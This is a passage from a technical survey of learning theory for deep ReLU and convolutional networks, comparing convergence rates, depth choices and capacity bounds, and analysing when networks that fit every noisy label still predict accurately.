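At d = 10 and r = 8, the minimax rate for a million samples is about 0.0002, roughly 50 times smaller than the theorem's 0.01. There is a gap for every target the theorem covers, because the minimax exponent 2r/(2r + d) is more than 1/2 when r is above 2 + d/2, while the theorem's exponent is 1/3. The minimax exponent approaches 1 as the target gets smoother, but the theorem's does not change. Zhou and Huo acknowledge that they do not reach the minimax rate and leave open whether deep convolutional networks can.

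The 2/d that the proof dropped accounts for only part of the gap between the theorem's guarantee and the minimax value. If the squared approximation error falls like L^(−a) and the capacity grows like L^b, the sum L^(−a) + L^b/n is smallest, up to a constant, at depth n^(1/(a+b)), where it is of order n^(−a/(a+b)). The theorem has a = 1 and b = 2, so its bound falls like n^(−0.333). Restoring the 2/d to a gives a = 1.2 at d = 10, which improves the exponent to 0.375. For a million samples, the best network then has about 75 layers and a guarantee of 0.0056, which is still nearly 30 times the minimax value.

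Most of the loss comes from the mismatch between a and b. The lower bound of Achour and colleagues would in principle allow a class with capacity C to reach a squared error of about C^(−2r/d), which is L^(−3.2) when C = L² and r/d = 0.8. The convolutional proof includes the sample error for capacity L², but its approximation result achieves only L^(−1.2) with that class.

### Fixed-width networks that reach the minimax rate

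For fully connected networks, the two exponents do match. In *On the rate of convergence of fully connected deep neural network regression*, Kohler and Langer (2019) studied ReLU networks with constant width and a depth L that grows with n. They proved that such a network with W weights can approximate an r-smooth function with an error of order W^(−2r/d), compared with W^(−r/d) in earlier results for sparse networks. At constant width, W is proportional to L, so the squared error is of order L^(−4r/d).

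The extra factor of 2 in the exponent comes from storing several numbers in one weight. The usual construction, which Nagler describes, divides the input cube into K^d small cells and replaces f₀ in each cell with a Taylor polynomial, which leaves an error of order K^(−r). The network must find the cell that contains x, look up the coefficients of its polynomial and evaluate it. If each weight stores one coefficient, a constant-width network of depth L has room for about L cells, and the error is L^(−r/d). But a weight can hold many coefficients in its binary digits, as in the lower-bound construction of Bartlett and colleagues. With about L digits per weight and L layers to read them, the network has room for about L² cells, and the error drops to L^(−2r/d).

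The capacity of a constant-width network is of order L², up to a logarithm, just as in the convolutional case. Setting the two parts of the error equal gives

L^(−4r/d) = L²/n, so L = n^(d/(2d+4r))

and at that depth both parts equal n^(−2r/(2r+d)), the minimax rate. For d = 10, r = 8 and a million samples, the formula gives about 14 layers and an error of 0.0002. Doubling the depth quadruples the capacity of both kinds of network, but it divides the squared approximation error by 9.2 here and by only 2.3 in the convolutional proof. Rougher targets call for deeper networks. With r = 1 the same formula gives 316 layers, and the error is 0.1.

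The formula that gives 14 layers leaves out constants, and the fixed width is not small, so 14 is not a practical recommendation. *Optimal Tradeoffs Between Network Size and Parameter Magnitude in Neural Approximation* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) lists the widths that various constructions need. One for general smoothness uses 25d + 31 neurons per layer, which is 281 for d = 10. Fourteen such layers have just over a million parameters, so at n = 10^6 the network would have more parameters than samples. In the theory, the ratio of parameters to samples becomes small as n grows, but a million samples is not enough for that.

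It is unclear whether the convolutional networks can store digits in the same way. *Optimal rates of approximation by shallow ReLUᵏ neural networks* (2023) gives an error bound of L^(−r/d) for convolutional networks of the type Zhou and Huo use, when the target is moderately smooth. Fully connected networks that don't store digits have the same rate. According to the paper, storing digits doubles the exponent for fully connected networks, but it gives no such result for convolutional ones.

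### Limiting the weights of a convolutional network

The other way to fix the mismatch is to reduce the capacity, which Yang, Feng and Zhou (2024) did in *On the rates of convergence for learning with convolutional neural networks* by limiting the weights. Each layer of their networks has length d and six channels.

In Petersen and Zech's covering argument, the bound multiplies the number of parameters by the depth L because each later layer can magnify a rounding error in the weights by a constant factor. Yang and colleagues instead limit the product of all the layers' magnification factors to some power of L. A rounding error can then grow by at most that product, wherever in the network it starts, so each weight adds only a term of order log L to the logarithm of the covering number. The total is of order L·log L, compared with L²·log L in the general bound.

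For targets with smoothness r below (d + 3)/2, Yang and colleagues give a squared approximation error of L^(−2r/d). Balancing this against L/n gives a depth of n^(d/(2r+d)) and the minimax rate, up to logarithmic factors. Zhou and Huo's theorem applies only to smoother targets. At d = 10 it requires r above 7, while this result requires r below 6.5. For targets smoother than (d + 3)/2, Yang and colleagues give a squared approximation error of L^(−1−3/d), which is L^(−1.3) at d = 10. With a capacity of order L, the general formula then gives an exponent of 1.3/2.3, or 0.565, compared with a minimax exponent of 0.615 at r = 8.

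The table compares these results for the same problem, with d = 10, r = 8 and a million samples, leaving out logarithms and constants.

| Network | Squared approximation error | Capacity | Best depth | Error at that depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and Huo, as stated | L^(−1) | L² | 100 | 0.01 |
| The same, keeping the 2/d | L^(−1.2) | L² | 75 | 0.0056 |
| Yang and colleagues, limited weights | L^(−1.3) | L | 406 | 0.0004 |
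| Kohler and Langer, fixed width | L^(−3.2) | L² | 14 | 0.0002 |

The recommended depth ranges from 14 to 406 layers for the same target and amount of data. At 406 layers, Zhou and Huo's capacity term alone is 0.16, about 400 times the guarantee for the weight-limited network of that depth. The two families aren't identical, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that the penalty for going deeper than n^(1/3) layers comes from allowing weights of any size, and that depth by itself need not slow the rate. Ordinary training doesn't limit the product of magnification factors, so the better guarantee doesn't automatically apply to networks trained that way.

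### Trading depth for width

If width can grow too, there is no single best depth. Schmidt-Hieber's 2020 design has a depth of order log n and a width of order n^(d/(2r+d)), with most of the weights equal to zero and none larger than 1. For a million samples and the usual d and r, that is about 14 layers of 203 neurons. The fixed-width design also has 14 layers at this sample size, but only by coincidence, since at n = 10^12 it has 203 layers and Schmidt-Hieber's has 28. Li and colleagues summarise the error rate of Schmidt-Hieber's design as the minimax rate times (log n)³. At a million samples that factor is about 2,600, which raises the rate from 0.0002 to 0.53.

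Zero weights are awkward in practice because the theorem does not specify which weights should be zero. Kohler and Langer's second design achieves good rates without this sparsity, which earlier proofs had suggested was necessary. The network is fully connected, with a depth of order log n, and needs a width of only about n^(d/(2d+4r)), up to logarithmic factors.

Constructions from 2025 and 2026 fill in the shapes between these extremes. For r-smooth targets, Nagler reaches an error of order

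(width²·depth²·log(width))^(−r/d)

for every combination of width and depth, with weights no larger than 1. No other class with the same capacity can do better, up to constants. A network with 5 layers and a network with 50 can therefore reach the same rate, as long as the product of width and depth is about right. The logarithm is what the new proof adds. Earlier constructions stored each Taylor coefficient separately, to full accuracy, which took a number of digits that grew like the logarithm of the network's size. In a smooth function, neighbouring cells have similar coefficients. Nagler's network stores only how the coefficients change from cell to cell (more exactly, their higher-order differences), using one digit for each, and reconstructs the values by adding up.

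With a different activation function, depth need not grow with the number of samples. Li and colleagues designed one from a triangular wave and an exponential piece, and proved minimax rates without logarithmic factors for networks of 19 hidden layers when r is at most 1. Larger weights can make up for smaller width, and vice versa. Up to constants, with d = 10, r = 1 and a million samples, the network can have either about 316 neurons per layer with weights restricted to −1, 0 and 1, or only 23 neurons per layer with weights as large as e^100,000. The second network is impractical to train, but it shows that the capacity of a class depends on the size of its weights as well as the number of neurons.

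ReLU networks don't allow this exchange. At fixed depth, their worst-case error is of order (width²·log(width))^(−r/d) even with weights of unlimited size, so the width has to grow to reduce the error. This is because a ReLU network of fixed size can oscillate only a limited number of times along a line, whatever its weights, while the triangular wave can oscillate as often as we like with a large enough weight on its input.

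### Why very large weights spoil the rate

For ReLU networks of depth L whose weights are at most B, Nagler uses a covering bound of the form width²·L²·log(width × B). If B grows like a power of the width, the bound changes only by a constant factor. If B grows exponentially with L, the logarithm grows in proportion to L, and the capacity of a fixed-width network goes from order L² to order L³.

Yang's construction, the best for general smoothness in 2025, had weights of at least this size. Its approximation error was nearly as good as Nagler's, but the larger weights added capacity to the network class without improving the approximation. With a = 4r/d and b = 3, the general formula gives a rate of n^(−4r/(3d+4r)). For the running example, the exponent falls from 0.615 to 0.516, and the error bound for a million samples rises from 0.0002 to 0.0008.

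This loss comes from one method of proof. Its covering number compares networks over all possible inputs, and networks with huge weights can differ greatly between the sample points. A proof that uses the pseudo-dimension, which ignores the size of the weights, recovers the minimax rate up to logarithmic factors. Yang and Fan (2026), in *Approximation and learning of anisotropic and mixed smooth functions*, credit this result to Yang's 2025 work. That proof doesn't work for the wave-like activation function that Li and colleagues designed, because the pseudo-dimension is then infinite for a network of any size. In that case, only the limit on the weights keeps the sample error finite.

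### Other kinds of target

All these depth formulas depend on what we assume about f₀, and assuming the same smoothness r in every input is crude. Yang and Fan let the smoothness differ between inputs. They write rⱼ for the smoothness of f₀ in the j-th input, define a combined smoothness t by 1/t = 1/r₁ + … + 1/r_d, and prove an approximation error of (width × depth)^(−2t). When every rⱼ equals r, t is r/d and we recover the earlier rate. A target with smoothness 2 in two inputs and 32 in the other eight has t = 0.8, the same as a target with smoothness 8 in all ten, so the same depth suits both.

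For finitely smooth targets, width and depth are interchangeable in these bounds. Lai, Sun and Wang (2026), in *Approximation of Analytic Functions by ReLU Neural Networks*, found that this is not true for analytic functions, which are infinitely smooth and equal their own Taylor series near every point. For these functions, the error is of order width^(−C·L^τ), where L is the depth, C is a constant and τ depends on the network's shape. Depth matters more than width because it is in the exponent. But τ reaches 1 only if the width grows roughly like L^d, where d is the input dimension. At constant width, τ is 1/(d + 2), so with d = 10 it takes 4,096 times the depth to double the exponent. According to the bounds we have, a very deep, narrow network is therefore a poor choice for analytic targets.

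Ma and Yang (2026), in *Minimax rates for learning spectral Barron functions by deep ReLU neural networks*, study functions whose high-frequency components are small in total, as measured by a smoothness index b. A network with depth of order (log n)² reaches a rate of n^(−(d+2b)/(2d+2b)), which is minimax up to logarithmic factors and faster than n^(−1/2) for any input dimension d. For an image of 2,352 numbers and b = 1, ten times as much data reduces the error by more than two thirds, compared with about 1.5% under ordinary smoothness with r = 8. For images, the predicted rate depends far more on the assumed target class than on the choice of depth.

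### Zhou and Huo's simulations

Zhou and Huo tested their rate on simulated data. They drew inputs with 10, 30, 50 or 100 coordinates, each uniform between −10 and 10, and generated labels from

y = sin(‖x‖⁴) + cos(‖x‖⁴) + noise

where ‖x‖ is the length of the vector x and the noise has variance 0.01. The sample size ran from 100 to 6,000. The filters had s = 2, and the depth was n^(1/3) rounded up, which is 5 layers for the smallest sample and 19 for the largest. They trained with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, and measured the root-mean-square error (RMSE) on 2,000 new cases without noise. Because the test labels have no noise, the square of this RMSE estimates the excess error directly.

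The RMSE fell as n grew and then levelled off at a constant, and it varied less between runs. Zhou and Huo read this as confirmation that the excess error converges to zero. That would require the RMSE itself to approach zero, and levelling off at a positive constant would be evidence against it. A predictor that always returns zero has an RMSE of about 1, because the square of sin u + cos u is 1 + sin 2u, which averages 1 over a cycle. Networks that start out worse than this and gradually learn to predict values near zero would also produce a falling curve that flattens.

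The target makes this outcome likely. For d = 10, ‖x‖² is usually between about 145 and 522. Over that range ‖x‖⁴ increases by about 250,000, and the target goes through about 40,000 cycles. Even a method designed around the fact that the target depends only on ‖x‖ would have at most 6,000 samples to fit those cycles. A general-purpose network would also have to learn that the target depends only on ‖x‖.

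The runs also do not meet the theorem's conditions. The approximation result needs at least 2d/(s − 1) layers, which is 20 for d = 10 and 200 for d = 100, and the deepest network had 19. The theorem therefore guarantees only the trivial bound on clipped predictions in every run. The target is infinitely smooth, but the theorem's constant contains the square of a norm that adds up the target's derivatives. After the inputs are rescaled to lie between −1 and 1, each differentiation typically makes the function more than 10,000 times larger, and the theorem requires at least eight derivatives.

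The networks in the simulations also cannot be expected to fit the noisy labels exactly at the largest sample size, 6,000, because they have only 676 parameters for d = 10 and 2,476 for d = 100 if every neuron has its own bias. The theorem that the simulations were meant to illustrate does not require an exact fit.

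## Can a network fit every noisy label and keep the same convergence rate?

For large n, the networks in the depth formulas are too small to fit n noisy labels exactly. But any of them can be enlarged to do so while barely changing its error on new data. The added part produces a very narrow spike at each training point, just tall enough to bring the prediction there to the label. Lin, Wang and Zhou (2021), in *Generalization Performance of Empirical Risk Minimization on Over-parameterized Deep ReLU Nets*, proved this for fully connected networks, and Zhou and Huo designed a version for convolutional ones. Both papers call the original network the teacher and the enlarged one the student.

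### One spike per training point

Three ReLU neurons are enough to make a spike of half-width ε:

φ(u) = (ReLU(u + ε) − 2·ReLU(u) + ReLU(u − ε)) / ε

φ is zero when u < −ε because all three neurons are off. The first neuron switches on at u = −ε, and φ rises with slope 1/ε until it reaches 1 at u = 0. The second then switches on, and φ falls with slope −1/ε until it reaches zero at u = ε. The third switches on there, and φ stays at zero.

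With a single input and a teacher g, the student is

f(x) = g(x) + Σᵢ (yᵢ − g(xᵢ))·φ(x − xᵢ)

If ε is less than half the smallest distance between two training points, the spikes don't overlap. At xᵢ only the i-th spike is non-zero, so the prediction is g(xᵢ) + (yᵢ − g(xᵢ)) = yᵢ.

Suppose x is uniform between 0 and 1 and the regression function is f₀(x) = x. The teacher is g(x) = x + 0.1, which has an excess error of 0.01. There are three training points, with noise of +0.5, −0.5 and +0.5.

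| x | Label | Teacher's prediction | Height of the spike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | +0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| 0.8 | 1.3 | 0.9 | +0.4 |

With ε = 0.001, the middle spike is −600·(ReLU(x − 0.499) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(x − 0.501)). The teacher's average squared error on the three points is 0.23 and the student's is zero. The student's excess error, the integral of its squared distance from f₀, is 0.01 + 0.493ε.

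| Half-width ε | Share of the interval under spikes | Student's excess error | Steepest slope of a spike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 30% | 0.0347 | 12 |
| 0.01 | 6% | 0.0149 | 60 |
| 0.001 | 0.6% | 0.0105 | 600 |
| 0.0001 | 0.06% | 0.01005 | 6,000 |

As the spikes get narrower, the student's excess error approaches the teacher's. The classical argument against interpolation assumed a predictor that varies gradually, but the student's prediction returns to the teacher's a very short distance from each training point.

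The spikes get steeper quickly as n grows. If 1,000 points fall at random on the unit interval, the closest two are typically about a millionth apart. The half-width then has to be below about 5 × 10^(−7), so a spike of height 0.5 has a slope of about a million. For a million points, the slope is about 10^12, and many of the points would be indistinguishable in single-precision arithmetic.

### Interpolating rules from statistics

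Statisticians showed that interpolation and low error are compatible before this was proved for deep networks. The oldest example is the nearest-neighbour rule, which predicts the label of the closest training point. In classification, its error rate tends to at most twice the lowest possible rate as n grows. In regression, it copies the noise in the labels, so its excess error settles near the noise variance.

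Belkin, Hsu and Mitra (2018), in *Overfitting or perfect fitting?*, analysed a rule that divides the space between the training points into simplices (triangles for d = 2, tetrahedra for d = 3) with training points at the corners. Within each simplex, it interpolates linearly between the corner labels, so every prediction is a weighted average of d + 1 labels. For a new point at a random position in its simplex, the squared weights add up to 2/(d + 2) on average, so that fraction of the noise variance remains. With a noise variance of 0.25, the excess error tends to at most 0.042 for d = 10 and 0.0002 for an image of 2,352 numbers, but never to zero for a fixed d. This limit also assumes simplices so small that the target hardly changes inside them, which would take an infeasible number of images.

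To get an excess error that does go to zero, a rule must average over more and more labels while still returning yᵢ at xᵢ. A weighted average can do both if the weights become infinite at zero distance:

f(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ(x)·yᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ(x), where wᵢ(x) = ‖x − xᵢ‖^(−a) if ‖x − xᵢ‖ ≤ h, and 0 otherwise

Donald Shepard used weights of this kind in 1968 to reconstruct smooth surfaces from scattered measurements. According to *Beyond Benign Overfitting in Nadaraya-Watson Interpolators* (2025), Luc Devroye and colleagues proved the first statistical guarantee 30 years later. They showed that the error of one such rule goes to zero, but did not establish how fast.

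Belkin, Rakhlin and Tsybakov (2018), in *Does data interpolation contradict statistical optimality?*, proved that the rule reaches the minimax rate n^(−2r/(2r+d)) for targets with smoothness r up to 2. A ball of radius h contains about n·h^d training points, so averaging over it reduces the noise to order 1/(n·h^d). The target varies by about h^r within the ball, which adds an error of order h^(2r). Both terms have the minimax order when h = n^(−1/(2r+d)). The infinite weights don't change this rate if a is less than d/2, because the average of the squared weights is then finite.

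The rule fits individual labels only very locally. With d = 1, r = 1 and n = 1,000 uniform points, the radius is h = 0.1, so a typical prediction averages about 200 labels. If a = 0.49, a single label carries half the total weight only within about 5 × 10^(−7) of its point, and all 1,000 of these intervals together cover about a thousandth of the line. *Deep learning* (2021) treats the rule as a smooth estimate with small spikes added at the data points. In a one-dimensional example in *Fit without fear* (2021), the rule is far from optimal at most of the training points because it reproduces their noise.

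After seeing this result, Belkin, Hsu and Mitra tightened the analysis of their own similar rule, which averages over the k nearest neighbours, and found that it also reaches the minimax rate. Both rules are averages with positive weights, and such averages cannot benefit from more than two degrees of smoothness. For d = 10 and r = 8, their rate is about n^(−0.286), while n^(−0.615) is possible.

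These predictors can have low average error and still be unreliable in places. Belkin, Hsu and Mitra consider any interpolating classifier whose error rate approaches the lowest possible one, on data where every label has some chance of being wrong. As n grows, the region where it disagrees with the best classifier shrinks to zero volume but comes arbitrarily close to every possible input, because it contains every wrongly labelled training point and eventually there is one near any given input. They suggest this as a mechanism for adversarial examples, which are inputs altered imperceptibly to make a network misclassify them. The theorem covers only the limit and doesn't establish how hard such inputs are to find, so the link to real networks is a conjecture.

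### Fully connected networks at the minimax rate

Belkin, Rakhlin and Tsybakov left open whether overparameterised networks could, like their rule, fit every noisy label and keep the same convergence rate. Lin and colleagues showed that some do, for targets of any smoothness.

With d inputs, their spikes are small boxes. For each coordinate, four ReLU neurons make a function that is 1 near the training point's coordinate and 0 a little further away. A neuron in the next layer adds up the d results, subtracts d − 1 and applies the ReLU, so it returns 1 only if every coordinate is close and 0 as soon as one is not. If Bᵢ(x) is the box function for training point i, the student is approximately

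f(x) = Σᵢ yᵢ·Bᵢ(x) + g(x)·(1 − Σᵢ Bᵢ(x))

The student equals the teacher outside the boxes and equals the label at each training point. The formula multiplies two functions, which a ReLU network can only do approximately. Lin and colleagues do the multiplication with a small network that outputs exactly zero whenever either input is zero. At each training point 1 − Σᵢ Bᵢ(x) is zero, so the second term vanishes and the fit is exact.

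In high dimensions, the boxes can be wider than the spikes needed on a line. If 1,000 points are drawn uniformly from the ten-dimensional unit cube, boxes with sides of 0.1 around them cover at most a ten-millionth of the cube, and the chance that any of the boxes overlap is about 3%.

The general theorem takes any bounded ReLU network with L layers and width U as the teacher. For every ε (now the permitted distance from the teacher), infinitely many networks fit all n labels exactly and stay within ε of the teacher on average. Their depth is of order L + log(1/ε) and their width is of order n + U + log(1/ε). There are infinitely many because every sufficiently small box size gives a different network.

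To get a rate, Lin and colleagues take as teacher a network that empirical risk minimisation has already brought close to the minimax rate, and set ε below its error. Since that error is a power of n, log(1/ε) is of order log n. The result is that whenever the depth is at least of order log n, the first layer at least of order n neurons wide and the other layers at least of order log n wide, there are infinitely many interpolating networks with an excess error of order

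(n / log n)^(−2r/(2r+d))

Ignoring constants, this is 0.001 for d = 10, r = 8 and a million samples, compared with 0.0002 for the minimax rate. The theorem assumes that the noise lies between −1 and 1 and that the inputs don't concentrate too much in regions of tiny volume.

The same method works for any target for which somebody has found a good teacher. Lin and colleagues give two examples.

- **Additive targets** have the form h(f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d)), where h and the fⱼ are functions of one variable. If all of them have smoothness 1, the rate is n^(−2/3) up to logarithms, whatever the value of d. Smoothness 1 alone guarantees only n^(−1/6) at d = 10.
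- **Spatially sparse targets** are zero except in a few small cubes of the input space. If a target with d = 10 and r = 8 is non-zero in only 1% of the cubes, the error bound is about 17% of its usual size, provided n is large enough to locate those cubes.

One large architecture contains a good interpolating network for each of the three kinds of target, so its depth and width no longer have to match the target's smoothness, as they did in the last section. The difficulty is now choosing a good network from all those in the class that fit the data.

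All of the student's accuracy comes from the teacher. Adding the spikes to the teacher brings no benefit, and a lookup table that overrides the teacher at the n training inputs would have the same error on new data. The proof uses capacity only in the bound for the small teacher, and the rest deals with how far the student is from the teacher. The theorem still shows that fitting noise need not slow the convergence rate. It does not address which interpolating network gradient descent reaches.

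### Convolutional networks need enormous depth

A fully connected network can add neurons to a layer to produce the spikes. The convolutional networks of Zhou and Huo have a single short filter per layer, so they can grow only by adding layers, and the filters that carry the teacher's computation must also carry everything needed to compute the spikes.

Their spikes are simpler than boxes. They choose a direction ξ along which no two training inputs have the same position and use the one-dimensional spike from before, φ(ξ·x − ξ·xᵢ). Zhang and colleagues similarly project the inputs onto a line, but in their construction the correction at one point affects every point after it, while a spike returns to zero. In the full input space, each spike is a thin slab that runs across the whole domain, so a new case far from xᵢ can still fall inside it.

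The slabs add little error if they are thin enough. The student and the teacher make the same predictions outside the slabs, and their clipped predictions differ by at most 2M inside them, where M is the largest possible label. Their average distance is at most 2M times the square root of the probability that a new case falls in a slab. If no single input has positive probability, this bound goes to zero as the half-width does, for almost any choice of direction.

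The student has three groups of layers:

1. The first J₁ layers compute ξ·x and keep a copy of x.
2. The next J₂ layers run the teacher in the even-numbered positions of the list and carry ξ·x along in the first position. To keep the two apart, the student's filters are twice as long as the teacher's, with zeros in every other place.
3. The last J₃ layers copy ξ·x thousands of times, so that there are three neurons for each spike.

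Zhou and Huo's first theorem turns any teacher of this kind into an interpolating student with the same error guarantee. Their third theorem applies this to the teacher of depth n^α from the last section, so the student has the same convergence rate as the teacher, n^(−min{1−2α, α}) up to logarithmic factors.

The sizes follow from the formulas in the theorem. With n = 1,000 samples, d = 10, student filters of length s = 4 and α = 1/3, the numbers of layers are

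- J₁ = 2d²/(s − 1), rounded up, which is 67
- J₂ = n^(1/3), which is 10
- J₃ = 4n × 67 / 4, which is 67,000

The 67 in the last formula is the length of the list after the first two groups, and it equals J₁ only by coincidence. The theorem's construction adds 4,000 copies of that list, which take up 268,000 positions. Each layer adds only four positions, so the copies require 67,000 layers. Three copies per sample would be enough, but would still require about 50,000 layers. The student has about 270,000 adjustable parameters for 1,000 samples. For a million samples, the same formulas give about 427 million layers.

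The teacher has about n^(1/3) layers, but the interpolating network has on the order of n^(4/3), so the theorem doesn't show that interpolating networks of moderate depth are accurate. It also isn't evidence that depth helps, because the extra layers only make copies of one number.

### Interpolating networks that predict badly

The same construction gives very inaccurate networks if the teacher is inaccurate. Lin and colleagues prove this for noise-free data. They leave out the teacher and keep only the spikes, so the network reproduces every label and predicts zero almost everywhere else. If the target has size at least c (averaged over the inputs), the network's error is at least c/2. In the one-dimensional example, where f₀(x) = x, the excess error of such a network would be about 0.33, and more data would not reduce it.

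The class contains infinitely many of these bad networks and infinitely many good ones. All of them have zero training error, so empirical risk minimisation can return any of them. The theorems in the last section, by contrast, covered whichever network had the lowest training error. A rate for interpolating networks needs a further rule for choosing among them, such as a preference for small weights or the behaviour of a particular training algorithm. Zhou and Huo acknowledge that they cannot give necessary and sufficient conditions for convolutional networks to fit noise harmlessly.

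### Input distributions on which every exact fit fails

Some input distributions make all interpolating networks inaccurate. Kohler and Krzyżak (2019), in *Over-parametrized deep neural networks do not generalize well*, draw inputs from n fixed points, each with probability 1/n, and label every sample +1 or −1 by a coin toss. The regression function is zero everywhere, so a predictor that always returns zero has no excess error.

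When n samples are drawn from the n points, some points appear once, some several times, and about 37% not at all. At a point that appears once, an exact fit must predict +1 or −1, and its squared distance from f₀ is 1. At a point that appears k times, the labels may conflict, and the lowest training error comes from predicting their average, whose expected square is 1/k. Averaged over all the points, the excess error is at least about 0.48 for large n. The theorem guarantees a lower bound of 1/5 for every method that fits the data as well as possible or almost as well, whether or not it uses a network.

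Here, narrowing the spikes doesn't help, because a new case has a good chance of landing exactly on a training input. The positive theorems exclude such inputs by assumption: Zhou and Huo require that no single input has positive probability, and Belkin, Rakhlin and Tsybakov require a density that is bounded above and below. If we spread each of the n points into a tiny ball, accurate interpolating networks exist again, as long as their spikes are narrower than the balls.

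The example also uses a different distribution for each n. If the set of points were fixed, each point would repeat more often as n grew, and the averages would approach zero.

Kohler and Krzyżak connect this to training by proving that gradient descent on a very large network with a smooth activation function reaches nearly the lowest possible training error. It follows that the trained network has an excess error of at least 1/6 on some distribution, however large n is. The network is far too large to build. Even in the smallest case the theorem covers, with one input and two layers, it consists of n^37 small networks side by side and takes 2n^97 steps of gradient descent. The paper's title is broader than its result, which is that such networks fail on some distributions with repeated inputs. The result doesn't imply that they fail on typical data.

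### Experiments with wine scores and handwritten digits

Lin and colleagues also trained networks on two small data sets. The first has 4,898 Portuguese white wines, each with 11 measurements, such as acidity and alcohol content, and a quality score between 0 and 10 from human tasters. They trained on two thirds of the wines and tested on the rest. The second has 291 MNIST images of the digits 0 and 1, of which they used 221 for training. The network had to predict −1 for a zero and +1 for a one.

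The networks had one, two or four hidden layers with up to 2,000 neurons each, and Adam ran for 50,000 iterations. The table gives the root mean squared error (RMSE) on the wine data. The comparison methods are ridge regression (a linear model with a penalty on large weights) and three kernel methods, which base each prediction on how similar the new case is to the training cases.

| Method | Training error | Test error |
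|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 0.534 | 0.735 |
| Kernel ridge regression | 0.668 | 0.706 |
| Support vector regression | 0.628 | 0.696 |
| Kernel interpolation | 0.000 | 13.031 |
| Network with four hidden layers, good case | 0.000 | 0.668 |
| Network of spikes only | 0.000 | 5.931 |

The last three methods all fit the training data exactly, but their test errors differ by a factor of almost 20. The network of spikes has about the same error as predicting zero for every wine, since the scores average just under 6. On the digits, the trained network had a test error of 0.097, compared with 0.135 for kernel interpolation and 0.304 for ridge regression. The wine data are a better test of whether fitting noise is harmless, because the digits have only 70 test images and their labels of zeros and ones contain hardly any noise.

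Even there, the advantage over support vector regression is only 4%, and part of it may come from duplicate wines. Lin and colleagues report removing duplicates when they built the network of spikes. If they left them in for the other methods, some test wines were also in the training set, and an interpolating network predicts those perfectly.

They also tracked the test error during training. In networks with four hidden layers of 2 or 40 neurons each, it fell and then rose again, as classical theory predicts, but with 2,000 neurons per layer it never rose. They call both smaller networks underparameterised, but the one with 40 neurons per layer has about 5,400 weights and biases for 3,265 training wines. By that count it was overparameterised, yet it did not interpolate.

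Lin and colleagues say that the improvement with width does not always occur and that they "only choose a good trend" from several trials. The training curves also come from a single run chosen from many. When they varied the step size and the initial weights, Adam sometimes reached zero training error with a much larger test error. Choosing favourable runs is a legitimate way to show that accurate interpolating networks exist, which was their stated purpose, but we can't use those runs to estimate how often ordinary training finds one.

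## When does fitting noise cost accuracy?

The simplest rule for choosing among solutions that fit the data exactly is to take the one with the smallest weights, called the minimum-norm interpolant. This solution has an explicit formula for linear and kernel regression, which theorists have used to calculate how much accuracy a model loses by fitting noisy labels.

### Minimum-norm linear regression

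Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, assumed that each label is a weighted sum of features plus noise of variance σ². Their model has more features than samples, so many settings of the weights fit all n labels. Gradient descent started at zero converges to the one with the smallest norm.

The cost of the noise depends on how much the data vary in different directions of the feature space. Choose axes along which the data are uncorrelated, and let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the variances along them. Set aside the k directions with the largest variances. Two effective ranks then measure how many of the other directions matter:

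ρₖ = (λₖ₊₁ + λₖ₊₂ + …) / λₖ₊₁

Rₖ = (λₖ₊₁ + λₖ₊₂ + …)² / (λₖ₊₁² + λₖ₊₂² + …)

If m directions of equal variance remain, both ranks equal m. If one direction has nearly all the remaining variance, both are close to 1.

Let k* be the smallest k for which ρₖ is at least a certain constant times n, and let R be Rₖ at k = k*. The k* directions count as strong and the rest as weak. Fitting the noise then adds an expected excess error of order

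σ²·(k*/n + n/R)

The upper and lower bounds differ only by a constant factor. If k* exceeds a certain fraction of n, the excess error is at least a fixed fraction of σ².

Consider a case with n = 1,000 samples, ten strong directions of variance 1 and 100,000 weak directions of variance 0.00001. After the ten strong directions both ranks are 100,000, so k* is 10. The excess error is then about σ²·(10/1,000 + 1,000/100,000) = 0.02σ², or 2% of the noise variance, even though the model has 100 times as many weights as samples and reproduces every noisy label.

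### How weak directions absorb the noise

In this example, the squares of a sample's 100,000 weak features add up to about 1, while the products of two different samples' corresponding weak features typically add up to only about 0.003. The model can therefore raise its prediction at one training point by 0.5 by adding 0.5 times that point's weak features to the corresponding weights, which barely changes its predictions at other points.

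A new case's pattern of weak features overlaps slightly with the patterns of all 1,000 training cases. The corrections that fit the training noise therefore affect its prediction too, and they add up at random to an average squared error of 1,000 × 0.00001 × σ² = 0.01σ², which is the n/R term. The other 0.01σ² is the usual error from estimating ten weights from 1,000 noisy labels. The weak features serve the same purpose as the narrow spikes in the interpolating networks of the last section.

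The fingerprints also shrink the strong weights, as the ridge regression penalty does, but here by only about 0.1%. Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2023), in *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks*, call this effect self-induced regularisation.

A more exact formula is available for features that behave like independent Gaussian variables. Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, take it from earlier work that used methods from statistical physics. The noise contributes an excess error of

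σ²·S / (n − S), where S = Σqᵢ² and qᵢ = λᵢ / (λᵢ + κ)

and κ is the number that makes the qᵢ add up to n. Each qᵢ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how fully the model learns direction i. The table applies the formula to the example, with different numbers of weak directions whose variances always add up to 1.

| Weak directions | Excess error from noise |
|---|---|
| 1,100 | 9.1σ² |
| 2,000 | 1.0σ² |
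| 10,000 | 0.12σ² |
| 100,000 | 0.020σ² |
| 1,000,000 | 0.011σ² |

The model is near the double descent peak with 1,100 weak directions, but with a million it does almost as well as ordinary regression on only the ten strong directions, which has an excess error of 0.010σ².

### When the weak directions do harm

Weak directions can absorb signal as well as noise. The second term in Bartlett and colleagues' theorem accounts for this, and it is small only if ρ₀, the total variance divided by the largest variance, is much smaller than n. In the example, ρ₀ is 11.

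Ranade and Sahai (2026), in *The Fourth Quadrant*, analyse a case without label noise in which this condition fails. One direction has variance 100 and determines the label, and 50,000 others have variance 1, so ρ₀ is 501. With 500 samples, the minimum-norm interpolant puts half the correct weight on the useful direction. Its test error is 0.25, compared with 1 for always predicting zero. The best linear combination of the training examples reaches the same test error with about 15 samples, but it predicts about 26 at training points whose labels are all 1. Fitting the data exactly hurts accuracy here because the nuisance features in each example are so large that the model uses them to fit most of the label.

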